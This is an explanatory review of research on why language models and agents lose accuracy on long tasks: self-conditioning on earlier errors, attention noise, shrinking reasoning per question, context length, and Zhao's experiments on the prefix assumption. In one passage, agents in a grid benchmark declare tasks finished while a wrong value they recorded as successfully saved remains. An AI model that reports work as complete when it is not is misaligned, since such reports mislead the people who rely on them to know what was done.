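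In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) marked errors at each step, so it is possible to check whether a step came after earlier errors. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers, and flag the code if it had appeared before. The model's own answers stayed in the context.

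Over 20 runs, the model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, and its error rate for codes and sums stayed roughly level. But it got worse at recognising repeated codes, where the hazard rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. In most of the late errors, the model either failed to recognise a code from 150 or more steps back or reported a new code as a repeat. When codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, it missed no more of them late in the task than early on.

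Serval then restricted the count to steps with no earlier error of any kind. The hazard still rose, from about 0.11% to 1.3%, although this comparison is based on only eight errors. Self-conditioning may have added to the late errors, but it doesn't seem necessary for them.

In a further experiment, Serval planted a mistake at around step 100 by changing the count in the model's last answer to a number that was ten too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from there and was still exactly ten too high up to 20 steps later. The error persisted without causing new ones, since each later step added one to the previous count and would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. When a reminder of the true count preceded every message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

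The two studies are compatible. Adding one is much easier than looking up a value and adding a two-digit number, and one wrong count among a hundred right ones gives a model less of a pattern to imitate than a history with many errors. The ledger also shows that an error can make every later result wrong without raising the error rate per step.

### Do errors become less consistent?

If errors bred further errors, repeated runs of the same task should drift apart, because a run with an early slip would get worse while a luckier one stayed clean. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' failures are, though not what causes the inconsistency. They ran each question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes between runs:

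error = bias² + variance.

The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance. On the squared-error version, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0%, while a model that is right in 90% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 10% scores 90%. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a model makes many errors.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, software bugs and questions about AI safety. Failures were less consistent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers then split runs of the same question at the median length and compared the two groups. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar average accuracy. The same was true of software tasks in which the agent took more actions.

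Comparing runs of the same question controls for its difficulty, but it doesn't show that length causes the inconsistency. A model may reason for longer because it is already confused. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, which counts against the idea that longer reasoning is harmful in itself. The study also scores only final results, so it can't show whether the error rate per step went up.

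Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions, where their error-incoherence was lower. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though that trend was noisy.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that, on a set of mathematics problems, wrong answers from reasoning models coincided more often than those from models without reasoning. This is compatible with the apparently opposite finding of Hägele and colleagues, who compared long and short runs of the same model rather than different kinds of model. A reasoning model could tend towards certain wrong answers and still give more varied answers when it reasons for unusually long.

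### From a sum to an agent's work

The running sum is close to a worst case for self-conditioning. Its steps all look alike, so the model has a long series of examples to imitate, and the model gets no feedback when an answer is wrong. An agent's steps vary more, and a failed command usually produces an error message.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents by reviewing failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that something similar occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These estimates are based on manual judgements of runs in which the agent kept repeating its mistakes. Nobody altered the histories to test whether earlier errors caused later ones, and an agent may also repeat mistakes because the task is beyond its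 abilities.

Other work shows that agents can recover from errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the first. Agents recovered from 76.0% of second errors of the same type as the first, and from 47.5% of those of a different type. A history that contains a mistake and its repair may give the agent a good example to follow, although some types of error are probably just easier to fix both times.

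In ordinary conversations, too, earlier replies affect later ones only some of the time. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used a language model to classify 150 real conversations and found that the assistant relied too heavily on its earlier replies in about 14% of turns. In one case, it confused a new location in a story with an earlier one.

The largest difference between an agent's task and the running sum is that an agent's errors can change files, databases or bookings. Correcting the totals in the sum removes the error completely, because the error exists only in the text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens when the error is also saved outside the text. They used a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, and stopped the task at 319 points where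 the agent had saved a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over with different versions of the history.

With the history unaltered, the models got 50% of the next few unfinished squares right. When the history falsely showed the agent saving the correct value, they got 44% right. The wrong square was usually among those still to fix, and nothing in the altered history showed that it needed fixing. Adding a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length.

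A second experiment used simulated everyday apps and varied both the history and whether a change was in the database. When the change was missing, the share of tasks completed was 28% after a message reporting that it had succeeded and 45% after a message reporting that it had failed. When the change was in the database, the success message raised the share from 38% to 49%.

In this second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues created the mismatch between history and database themselves, but agents often produced one on their own in the grid benchmark. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that an agent declared finished, the grid still held a wrong value that the agent's history recorded as successfully saved.

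## Why does a longer task make models less accurate even without earlier errors?

On many tasks, a model is more likely to make its first mistake at any given step when the task is longer. Earlier mistakes can't explain this, because there are none before the first. Researchers have proposed several causes. Small inaccuracies in how a model reads its context may add up, the model may reason less about each part of a longer prompt, and a long context can itself reduce accuracy. Others have interpreted the drop in accuracy on large problems as a collapse of reasoning, but that explanation is harder to reconcile with the evidence on simple repetitive tasks.

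### Small attention errors that add up

A language model produces each token using attention, which gives every earlier token a weight and adds up their information according to those weights. When a model adds two long numbers, each step needs only one digit from each number and the carry, so all the other digits should get almost no weight. Raju and Netrapalli propose in *A model of errors in transformers* that models give these irrelevant digits slightly too much weight, and that the resulting errors accumulate.

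Their argument compares a real model with an imaginary one that does the task perfectly. At each step, both models compute a vector (a list of numbers), and the last layer outputs the token whose vector is closest to it. The real model's vector is slightly off. If the error is small, the closest token is still the right one, and outputting it removes the error, as rounding does. If the error is larger than some threshold, the model outputs a wrong token.

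The error grows with length because every token in the context can contribute to it. If these contributions were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would grow with the square root of the length. But a long number contains only ten different digits, and the model processes all of them with the same parameters, so the same inaccuracy recurs. Raju and Netrapalli therefore assume that the contributions point in the same direction, so the typical error grows in proportion to the length, c.

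An answer is entirely right if the largest error while the model writes it stays below the threshold, τ. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this largest error has q independent components, each following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σc. Writing r for qσ²/τ², the chance that the error stays below the threshold is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ(x, y) is the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity.

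The noise rate, r, sets the length at which errors become a problem. The average squared error is rc² times the squared threshold, so the typical error reaches the threshold when c is 1/√r. The other parameter, q, is the number of error directions, which is roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens. A higher q makes accuracy drop more abruptly around c = 1/√r.

When q is 2, the integral is easy to solve and the formula becomes

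accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table shows the formula's results for r = 0.0001, which makes the typical error reach the threshold at length 100. The last row has a constant error rate, chosen to match the q = 2 row at that length.

| | Length 50 | Length 100 | Length 200 | Length 400 | Length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 95% | 68% | 38% | 20% | 8% |
| q = 2 | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% | 1.0% |
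| q = 4 | 99.7% | 59% | 9% | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| Constant error rate | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% | 1.0% |

With q = 2, the model is much less likely to fail on short tasks than it would be under a constant error rate, and much more likely to fail on tasks of length 200. A test on short tasks would therefore overestimate its reliability on longer ones.

At very long lengths the order reverses. When c is large, the upper limit of the integral, y, is close to zero, e⁻ᵗ is close to 1, and the integral is about (2/q) × y^(q/2). Since y is proportional to 1/c², accuracy is proportional to c to the power −q. The same result follows without the integral. A very long answer is right only if all q components of the error are close to zero, and because their spread grows in proportion to c, each component's chance of being close to zero shrinks like 1/c. The paper's main text prints an exponent twice as large,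 but its appendix agrees with the one derived here.

With q = 2, doubling the length from 1,000 to 2,000 therefore cuts accuracy from 1% to about 0.25%, whereas a constant error rate would cut it to about 0.01%. Compared with a constant error rate, the noise model predicts that accuracy falls faster at moderate lengths and more slowly at extreme lengths, where success is already rare.

### How well the formula fits

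Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which reasoned before answering. They used about 200,000 prompts, typically 200 for each length. The eight tasks were reversing a list, updating a number through a chain of multiplications and additions, choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, multiplying, and adding in three ways.

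The formula fitted most of the curves well, although it overestimated how accurately Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed short lists. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected this model used different methods for different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure and avoided the word "addition". The formula then fitted all three models. The new prompt also cut the fitted noise rate by more than half for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by three quarters for DeepSeek R1.

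If errors arise because the model attends to the wrong digits, labelling the digits should reduce them. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on multiplication by telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, with the hundreds digit as the coefficient of x² and so on. The fitted noise rate fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, raising the length at which the typical error reaches the threshold from about 7 digits to about 16. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary one. The improvement supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because the prompt also made the model write out more steps and told it to check its conversions carefully.

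The good fit is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it looks, because several formulas with different justifications can describe a curve that stays high and then drops, as the work on letter-shifting and Pauli operators showed. Raju and Netrapalli found that errors growing with the square root of length fitted their data about as well as errors growing in proportion to length. They preferred proportional growth because it gave smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret.

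Even those values are puzzling. In the chain of multiplications and additions, q was 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the same wrong numbers were available to all three. The tests also scored only final answers, so they didn't measure attention and can't show whether a wrong answer began with a mistake in the model's written reasoning.

### Did reasoning collapse?

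The noise model competes with two older explanations of why models fail on larger problems. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem that involves choosing non-adjacent numbers. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it became nearly perfect at the sizes in its training data but failed at larger ones, even when the data included worked solutions. They concluded that models match fragments of calculations they have seen instead of learning the procedure, and that early errors then compound.

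Raju and Netrapalli tested newer models on two of the same tasks, multiplication and the non-adjacent numbers, and found that accuracy declined along their curve. They argue that accumulated noise explains this better than an inability to combine steps, particularly since models that write out their reasoning can do far longer calculations. But noise that grows steadily with length would not produce a sharp break at the edge of the training data, so Dziri and colleagues may well have been right about GPT-3.

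In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) argued that the accuracy of reasoning models collapses when problems become complex enough. They tested models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but began to fail with eight, which take 255.

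In every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. Giving them the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, or for a puzzle with checkers, made little difference. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, they also began to write less reasoning, though they usually had plenty of tokens left.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that part of the collapse came from the design of the test. One puzzle involved getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat, and the versions with six or more pairs had no solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes cut their list of moves short to save space. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials. This suggests that the models knew the procedure,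 but it doesn't show that they could carry it out for thousands of moves, since the computer running the program does that part.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and the tallest towers. They pointed out that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, which a shortened list of moves can't explain. To test whether unlucky token sampling caused the failures, they ran DeepSeek R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, and its accuracy still collapsed.

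The temperature test doesn't rule out attention noise, however. In Raju and Netrapalli's account, the error is already in the vector the model uses to compute its probabilities, so it would be there at any temperature.

Raju and Netrapalli also ran their own version of the Tower of Hanoi, always with ten disks, and varied how many moves the model had to list. They shuffled the labels on the disks so that a memorised solution would not help, and gave the model a rule that determines each move. Accuracy still fell as the list grew, in line with their formula. In their fits, the typical error reached the threshold after about 34 moves for DeepSeek R1, 62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

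Both teams therefore found that models make mistakes when carrying out a given procedure. They disagree about whether to call this a reasoning failure. For the Tower of Hanoi, accumulated error seems the better explanation, because accuracy fell with the number of moves even when the puzzle and the rule stayed the same.

Output length can't explain all of the results of Shojaee and colleagues. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, making its first mistake after about four moves, although the solution takes only 11. A failure that early has little to do with length. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of the river-crossing puzzle in training.

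### Less reasoning for each question

The drop in reasoning near the point of collapse suggests that models may also lose accuracy because they don't increase their effort enough when a prompt gives them more to do. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested this with unrelated questions. For each model, they selected questions it had answered correctly in each of three separate attempts. They then put 3 to 20 of these questions into one prompt, without changing their wording, and marked each answer separately.

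Most models did worse on the same questions when they had to answer several at once. Claude Opus 5's average accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it was given ten questions together from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems. Independent errors can't explain this drop, because they would make it less likely that all ten answers are right but wouldn't lower the accuracy of each one.

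Li and colleagues labelled the questions and counted the reasoning tokens that open-weight models used on each. In a prompt with k questions, each question received roughly kᵐ times as much reasoning as it did alone, with a median m of −0.54. At that value, a question in a prompt of ten got about 29% of the reasoning it got alone. Total reasoning still increased, but much more slowly than the number of questions. Li and colleagues call this an implicit budget because nothing in the prompt limited how much the models could write.

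Models shortened their reasoning by roughly the same share on all questions, but accuracy fell most on those that needed long reasoning when asked alone. The easy questions had apparently been getting more reasoning than they needed. On two sets of questions that need little reasoning, one about simple facts and the other about common sense, most models even became slightly more accurate when they answered six questions at a time.

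The researchers then gave models one question at a time and cut off the reasoning at the length that question had received in the combined prompt. Accuracy again fell most on questions that needed long reasoning, so too little reasoning can cause such losses even without other questions in the context. But the forced cuts reduced accuracy more than combining the questions had, probably because a model that shortens its own reasoning can still reach a conclusion. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the original loss came from shorter reasoning.

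The effect also varies between models. For Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open-weight model in the study, the median of m was −0.15, which means that a question in a group of ten gets about 71% of the reasoning it would get alone. In a separate comparison of three training stages of OLMo 3 7B, reasoning shrank at a similar rate at every stage, but the model from the final stage, which used reinforcement learning, lost less accuracy as a result. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 all the GPQA-Diamond questions, including those it didn't reliably solve, in random groups of six, its accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%.

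Li and colleagues suggest that an agent could have the same problem if a hard step in the middle of a long task gets too little reasoning. That is plausible, but they studied only independent questions of the same type, and an agent usually encounters its steps one at a time.

### Longer contexts and more items

Li and colleagues argue that context length was not responsible for their results, since nearly all responses fitted comfortably into the models' context windows. This rules out lack of space as the explanation, but length itself may still have reduced accuracy, because that effect can start long before the window is full.

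In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that adding irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them made models less accurate. They separately tested whether a model could still find the facts by asking it to recite them word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of context, Llama-3.1-8B could do this for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

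Replacing the text with blank space also reduced accuracy, though usually by less. In the strictest test, Du and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the filler, so the only difference from the short problem was the distance between the facts and the question. When Llama had to add up three variables from a list, its accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at a distance of 30,000 tokens.

The noise model can't explain that result, because blocked tokens can't add to the attention error. Some other effect of length must have caused the loss. Du and colleagues connect it with the range of distances that models see in training, which would make very distant facts harder to use. Models still lost accuracy, though, when the facts were moved right next to the question, after 30,000 blank tokens.

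Most of these large losses come from two small, old models. With blank filler, GPT-4o added the three variables perfectly at every length tested, and Gemini 2.0 got better at school mathematics. But a Claude model from the same period lost almost 68 points on general-knowledge questions. It is therefore hard to infer from this study how large the effect is in current models.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) separates the effect of context length from the effect of the number of items in the context. In the study, 16 models received between 2 and 2,000 items and had to give a combined result, such as how many film reviews were positive. Every model had judged each item correctly when given it alone. As the number of items grew, performance declined slowly at first and then collapsed. With 1,000 items, no model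 gave the right total more than 40% of the time.

The researchers then added irrelevant sentences to each item, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. For a given number of items, this made little difference. The number of items also correlated more strongly with success (−0.61) than total length did (−0.37), and among prompts with the same number of items, length had no clear correlation with success.

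Some of the decline with more items is what a constant error rate per item would produce. But in a version of the test where models also had to list their answer for each item, the mistakes were concentrated in too few runs for a constant rate to explain. Grok 4 Fast misjudged at least one item in 22% of its runs, and its failed runs contained 117 such mistakes on average. If errors were independent and equally likely on every item, that many mistakes would have been spread across far more runs.

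Du and colleagues and Chen and colleagues made different comparisons, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict. Du and colleagues compared short prompts with prompts that had thousands of extra tokens, and much of the loss in accuracy appeared within the first 7,000. Chen and colleagues used larger and newer models, and mostly compared long prompts with prompts about twice as long. They concede that the effect might have been stronger in extremely long contexts.

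### Which causes compete and which combine

When a model has the right procedure and still fails, as in the Tower of Hanoi, either attention noise or a collapse of reasoning could explain the failure. If noise is the cause, clearer labels or a more precise attention mechanism should help, even if the model understands the puzzle no better. When the model has to find the solution itself, both could contribute.

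Noise comes from attention to irrelevant tokens. Distance can add to that harm because it lowers accuracy even when those tokens receive no attention. Long tool output could affect an agent in both ways, by pushing the instructions further away and by filling the context with text that resembles what the agent needs.

The implicit budget and the effect of having many items may partly be the same thing, because a model that reads more reviews probably reasons less about each one. Chen and colleagues also limited every output to 20,000 tokens, which leaves only ten tokens per item when there are 2,000 items. This limit may cause some of the collapse at the largest sizes.

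More reasoning helps with a hard question, but it also lengthens the context in which attention errors accumulate. This may be one reason why no single amount of reasoning is best for all tasks, although none of these studies varied attention noise and the reasoning budget separately. Once any of these causes has produced a first error, self-conditioning can make further errors more likely.

The studies also don't show how much each cause contributes in an ordinary long task, where the number of steps, the amount of text and the reasoning per step all change together. Comparing the same steps in a short task and a long one would help, if researchers also recorded how much the model reasons about each step.

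## How can the effect of length be separated from the difficulty of the task?

Researchers can separate length from difficulty by giving a model the same steps twice, once as a complete task and once as the start of a longer one. Zhao did this in November 2026 with two open-weight reasoning models, and both made more mistakes on the shared steps when the task was longer. Ordinary benchmarks can't show this effect because their long and short tasks are different tasks.

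### What changes when benchmark tasks get longer

The short and long tasks behind METR's first time horizons are very different. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combines 66 single-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning tasks that take eight hours each. One of the shortest tasks is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom graphics-card code that makes a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster.

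The time a task takes humans doesn't fully capture such differences in difficulty. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for models, and that success rates jump at about one minute, where one set of tasks ends and another begins.

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, distinguish three reasons why success falls on longer tasks. More steps have to go right, the steps themselves may be harder, and earlier work may make later steps harder, for example by leaving bugs in the code. Their example is a coding agent that completes a single repair 80% of the time. If nothing else changed, it would complete four repairs 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If it actually completes all four 10% of the time, the extra chances to fail can't account for the whole drop. Peng and colleagues measure the rest as

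horizon residual = ln(expected success / actual success),

which is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, in this case. The expected success comes from running the same agent on each stage separately, starting from a correct state.

*R-Horizon* (2025) makes a comparison of this kind in mathematics by linking problems together. It removes a number from each problem and defines it through the previous answer, so a model with the right previous answer faces the original problem plus one small sum. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when given them one at a time. At that rate, it would solve all of five independent problems about 51% of the time, but it solved all five linked problems only 24.6% of the time. The gap shows that the problems were harder together than separately, but not which ones became harder or whether the links caused the difficulty.

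### The prefix assumption

Combining success rates at different lengths into one survival curve requires the prefix assumption, which is that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Under this assumption, the success rate on 24-step tasks estimates the chance that a run of a 48-step task is still correct halfway through.

Suppose a model completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 40% of 48-step tasks. If the prefix assumption holds, 80% of the long runs are correct at step 24, and half of those get through the remaining steps, so the hazard rises during the task. But perhaps only 50% of the long runs are correct at step 24, and 80% of those get through the rest, so the hazard falls. Both cases give the same final results, so someone who records only whether each task succeeded can't tell a rising hazard from a falling one.

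Zhao proved that this problem is general. If each task's chance of success falls with length, one can draw a single falling curve through the results, and a model that satisfies the prefix assumption will then fit them exactly. More runs or a better statistical method would not help. This matters for METR's data, where each task has only one length.

Results at the end of tasks can contradict the prefix assumption in special cases. The simplest is a longer task with a higher success rate, since a survival curve can't rise. Repeated runs of each task can reveal another. Suppose half of the 24-step tasks always succeed and the other half always fail, while every 48-step task succeeds half the time. Average success is 50% at both lengths. Under the prefix assumption, no task gets easier with length, so equal averages would mean that no task's success rate had changed. Half of the 48-step tasks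 should then always succeed and the other half always fail, which contradicts the results. However, when length makes the early steps harder, success usually just falls faster, which is consistent with the assumption.

### Designs that hold part of the task fixed

An early way to control difficulty was to keep the task the same and lengthen only the text around it. *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) hid two key paragraphs in padding to make inputs of 250 to 3,000 tokens. This tests the effect of longer input, but it doesn't add steps for the model to carry out.

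Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, controlled how many actions an agent's task needed by inserting steps between existing ones, such as permission checks in an operating system, or by combining several tasks into one. But a task with new steps in the middle no longer begins the same way as the short version, so comparing their early steps would not separate the effect of length from the effect of content.

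Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, came closer to separating length from difficulty with real coding agents. They collected 100 chains of related bugs, 304 bugs in all, from 54 Python projects. Agents worked on each bug in two versions of the code, one with correct fixes for all earlier bugs and one with the agent's own fixes. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, agents solved 58.9% of bugs with the correct earlier fixes and 36.5% with their own. In one chain, an agent had rewritten three files unrelated to the bug it was fixing. The fix for a later bug involved two of those files, and all eight tests for that bug failed.

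Letting agents keep their conversation from earlier bugs made almost no difference (36.9%), so most of the loss came from the state of the code rather than the longer history. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) found similar harm from inherited mistakes on the element-web project, where Gemini 3 Flash working on each milestone separately outperformed GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 working through them continuously.

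These comparisons hold the bug or milestone fixed and change what the agent inherits. They don't test the prefix assumption, which concerns steps the agent reaches without any earlier error. In ChainSWE, the agent also sees only one bug at a time, so it never receives a longer request.

### The same instance at two lengths

Zhao's design takes a long task and uses its first part as the short task. The model attempts each version several times, and a program records whether each run is correct at a checkpoint, here the last step of the short task. Under the prefix assumption, a run should be equally likely to reach the checkpoint without an error in either version.

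This test is closely related to the horizon residual, which Peng and colleagues split into one term per stage, ln(qᵢ/rᵢ). Here qᵢ is the chance of passing stage i from a correct starting point and rᵢ is the chance of passing it in the full run, both given that all earlier stages succeeded. Nothing precedes the first stage, so its term compares the chance of passing that stage on its own with the chance of passing it at the start of a longer task.

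Zhao used a sign-flip test to check whether a difference could be due to chance. The table gives an invented example with six instances, each run eight times at both lengths.

| Instance | Correct at step 24, short task | Correct at step 24, long task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| B | 7 | 4 | +3 |
| C | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| D | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| E | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| F | 5 | 6 | −1 |

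The differences add up to 11. If length had no effect on any instance, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs would be equally likely. Only three give a total of 11 or more: the one in the table, the one with six plus signs, and the one where E is negative instead of F. The chance of a total this high is therefore 3/64, or about 4.7%. With 100 instances there are too many combinations to list, so Zhao drew 20,000 at random.

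Comparing each instance with itself removes differences in difficulty between instances. The test assumes nothing about the shape of the hazard, but it does require independent runs. A low probability shows only that the two prompts gave some instances different chances of success. To attribute that difference to length, a researcher has to make sure that nothing else differs between the prompts.

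### Four experiments

The task in all four experiments was a chain of small calculations. The model received a starting value x₀ and two lists of coefficients, a and b, and had to compute

xₖ = aₖ × xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

for every step k. If x₀ is 1, a₁ is 2 and b₁ is 3, then x₁ is 5. All values stayed between 0 and 9, and the short task used the opening entries of the long task's lists, so the shared steps had the same answers.

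Each experiment used 100 new instances, each run eight times at every length, for a total of 800 runs per length. Zhao preregistered all four experiments, writing down the design and main analyses before seeing any results, but did not deposit the plans with an outside registry.

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. Its success rate was lower in the 48-step version for 65 instances, higher for 17 and the same for 18. The second experiment repeated the comparison and added the sampling settings that the model's developers recommend, which favour more likely tokens. The third broke the effect into parts. The fourth used another model, gpt-oss-20b, and Zhao doubled the lengths because this model had made no mistakes in the first 24 of 48 steps during calibration.

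| Experiment | Model and sampling | Steps in the two versions | Gap on the shared steps (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, recommended | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B, recommended | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
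| Second model | gpt-oss-20b, recommended | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

The prefix assumption failed every time. With the recommended settings in the replication, most of Qwen3-8B's gap between the 24-step and 48-step tasks appeared late in the shared steps, growing from 2 points at step 18 to 12.8 at step 24. Among runs with no earlier error, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 0.018 in the 24-step task and 0.134 in the 48-step task. For gpt-oss-20b, the gap began earlier in the shared steps. Its failure rate on steps 25 to 30 was 0.016 in the 48-step task and 0.072 in the 96-step task.

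The replication also included a 36-step version. Scores on the shared steps fell 9.4 points from 24 to 36 steps and another 3.4 points from 36 to 48, although the 95% interval for the second drop just includes zero.

Checkpoints also allow the two halves of a long run to be compared without the prefix assumption. If an instance's hazard were constant, its chance of completing 48 steps would be the square of its chance of completing 24. In the pilot, the success rate at 48 steps was on average 49.5 percentage points below that square, so for at least some instances the average hazard was higher in the second half. The same comparison for gpt-oss-20b at 96 steps gave a shortfall of 13.2 points.

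### Longer lists or more steps?

The longer task had longer lists and made the model compute more values. To separate these two effects, Zhao gave the model long lists but asked for only the first half of the values. This required an extra sentence telling the model where to stop. That sentence might have had an effect of its own, so Zhao also tested the short-list task with the same sentence added.

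These versions go from the short task to the long one in three changes. The first adds the sentence, the second lengthens the lists, and the third requires all the values and drops the sentence. A positive number in the table is a loss of accuracy on the shared steps, in percentage points.

| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Longer lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
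| More requested steps, sentence dropped | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total, before rounding of the parts | 9.5 | 31.5 |

Longer lists caused the largest loss in both models. For Qwen3-8B, this loss was larger than the total loss because the added sentence seems to have helped slightly, though that could be chance. The effect of asking for more steps was too small to distinguish from zero (−3.5 to 5.8), whereas the replication had found a loss of 3.7 points (0.3 to 7.5). If the sentence helps as much with long lists as with short ones, dropping it would be enough to explain the 1.3 points.

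For gpt-oss-20b, asking for more steps clearly caused a loss (6.4 to 16.5 points). Some of that loss came from runs that gave no usable answer, which made up 69 of 800 runs of the full 96-step task and at most 17 runs of any other version. When Zhao excluded such runs from every version, the loss shrank to 8.2 points but remained above zero. The lists therefore had a similar effect on both models, but the effect of asking for more steps differed.

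For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, far fewer than the thousands Du and colleagues used to study long contexts. But they also made the model's output 42% longer, so they could have reduced accuracy either by making entries harder to find or by lengthening the reasoning. Many mistakes look like lookup errors. In the 48-step version, 74 of 100 first errors on steps 19 to 24 matched the result of using a list entry one or two places from the correct one. Some of these matches must be coincidences, because the values are single digits. In a larger set of first errors, 68% matched a nearby entry, but 38% matched one five or six places away.

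### Dependent steps and a fresh start

Accuracy might fall more with length in a chain of calculations than in a set of separate ones, because each step needs the previous result. Zhao tested this in the third experiment by writing the correct previous value into every expression, which left Qwen3-8B with 24 or 48 independent sums and no lists to search.

The model got the first 24 independent sums right in 99.9% of runs when there were 24 in total and in about 96% when there were 48. The loss was 3.6 points, compared with 9.5 for the chain, which suggests that dependence makes the effect worse. Measured by the odds of failure, however, the effect was larger on the independent sums, where failures rose from about 0.1% to nearly 4%, a much larger proportional increase than on the chain.

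The result is inconclusive because the two scales disagreed and Zhao's plan did not cover that case. The comparison also changed two things at once, since the independent sums removed both the list lookup and the dependence between steps. It does confirm that length can hurt performance even when no step depends on another, as Li and colleagues found with unrelated questions. When the number of independent sums doubled, output per sum fell slightly, from 54 tokens to 48, which is consistent with an implicit budget. On the chain, output per step rose from 144 tokens to 195, so a shrinking budget is a less likely explanation there.

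In another version, the model calculated steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the true value of x₂₄. In blocks of six steps, the failure rate was between 0.014 and 0.046, about the same as in the first 24 steps of an ordinary short task. The later calculations were therefore no harder in themselves. The fresh start shortened the lists and removed the model's reasoning about the first half, and the experiment can't show which of these helped. In practice, a fresh start requires someone to verify the intermediate value.

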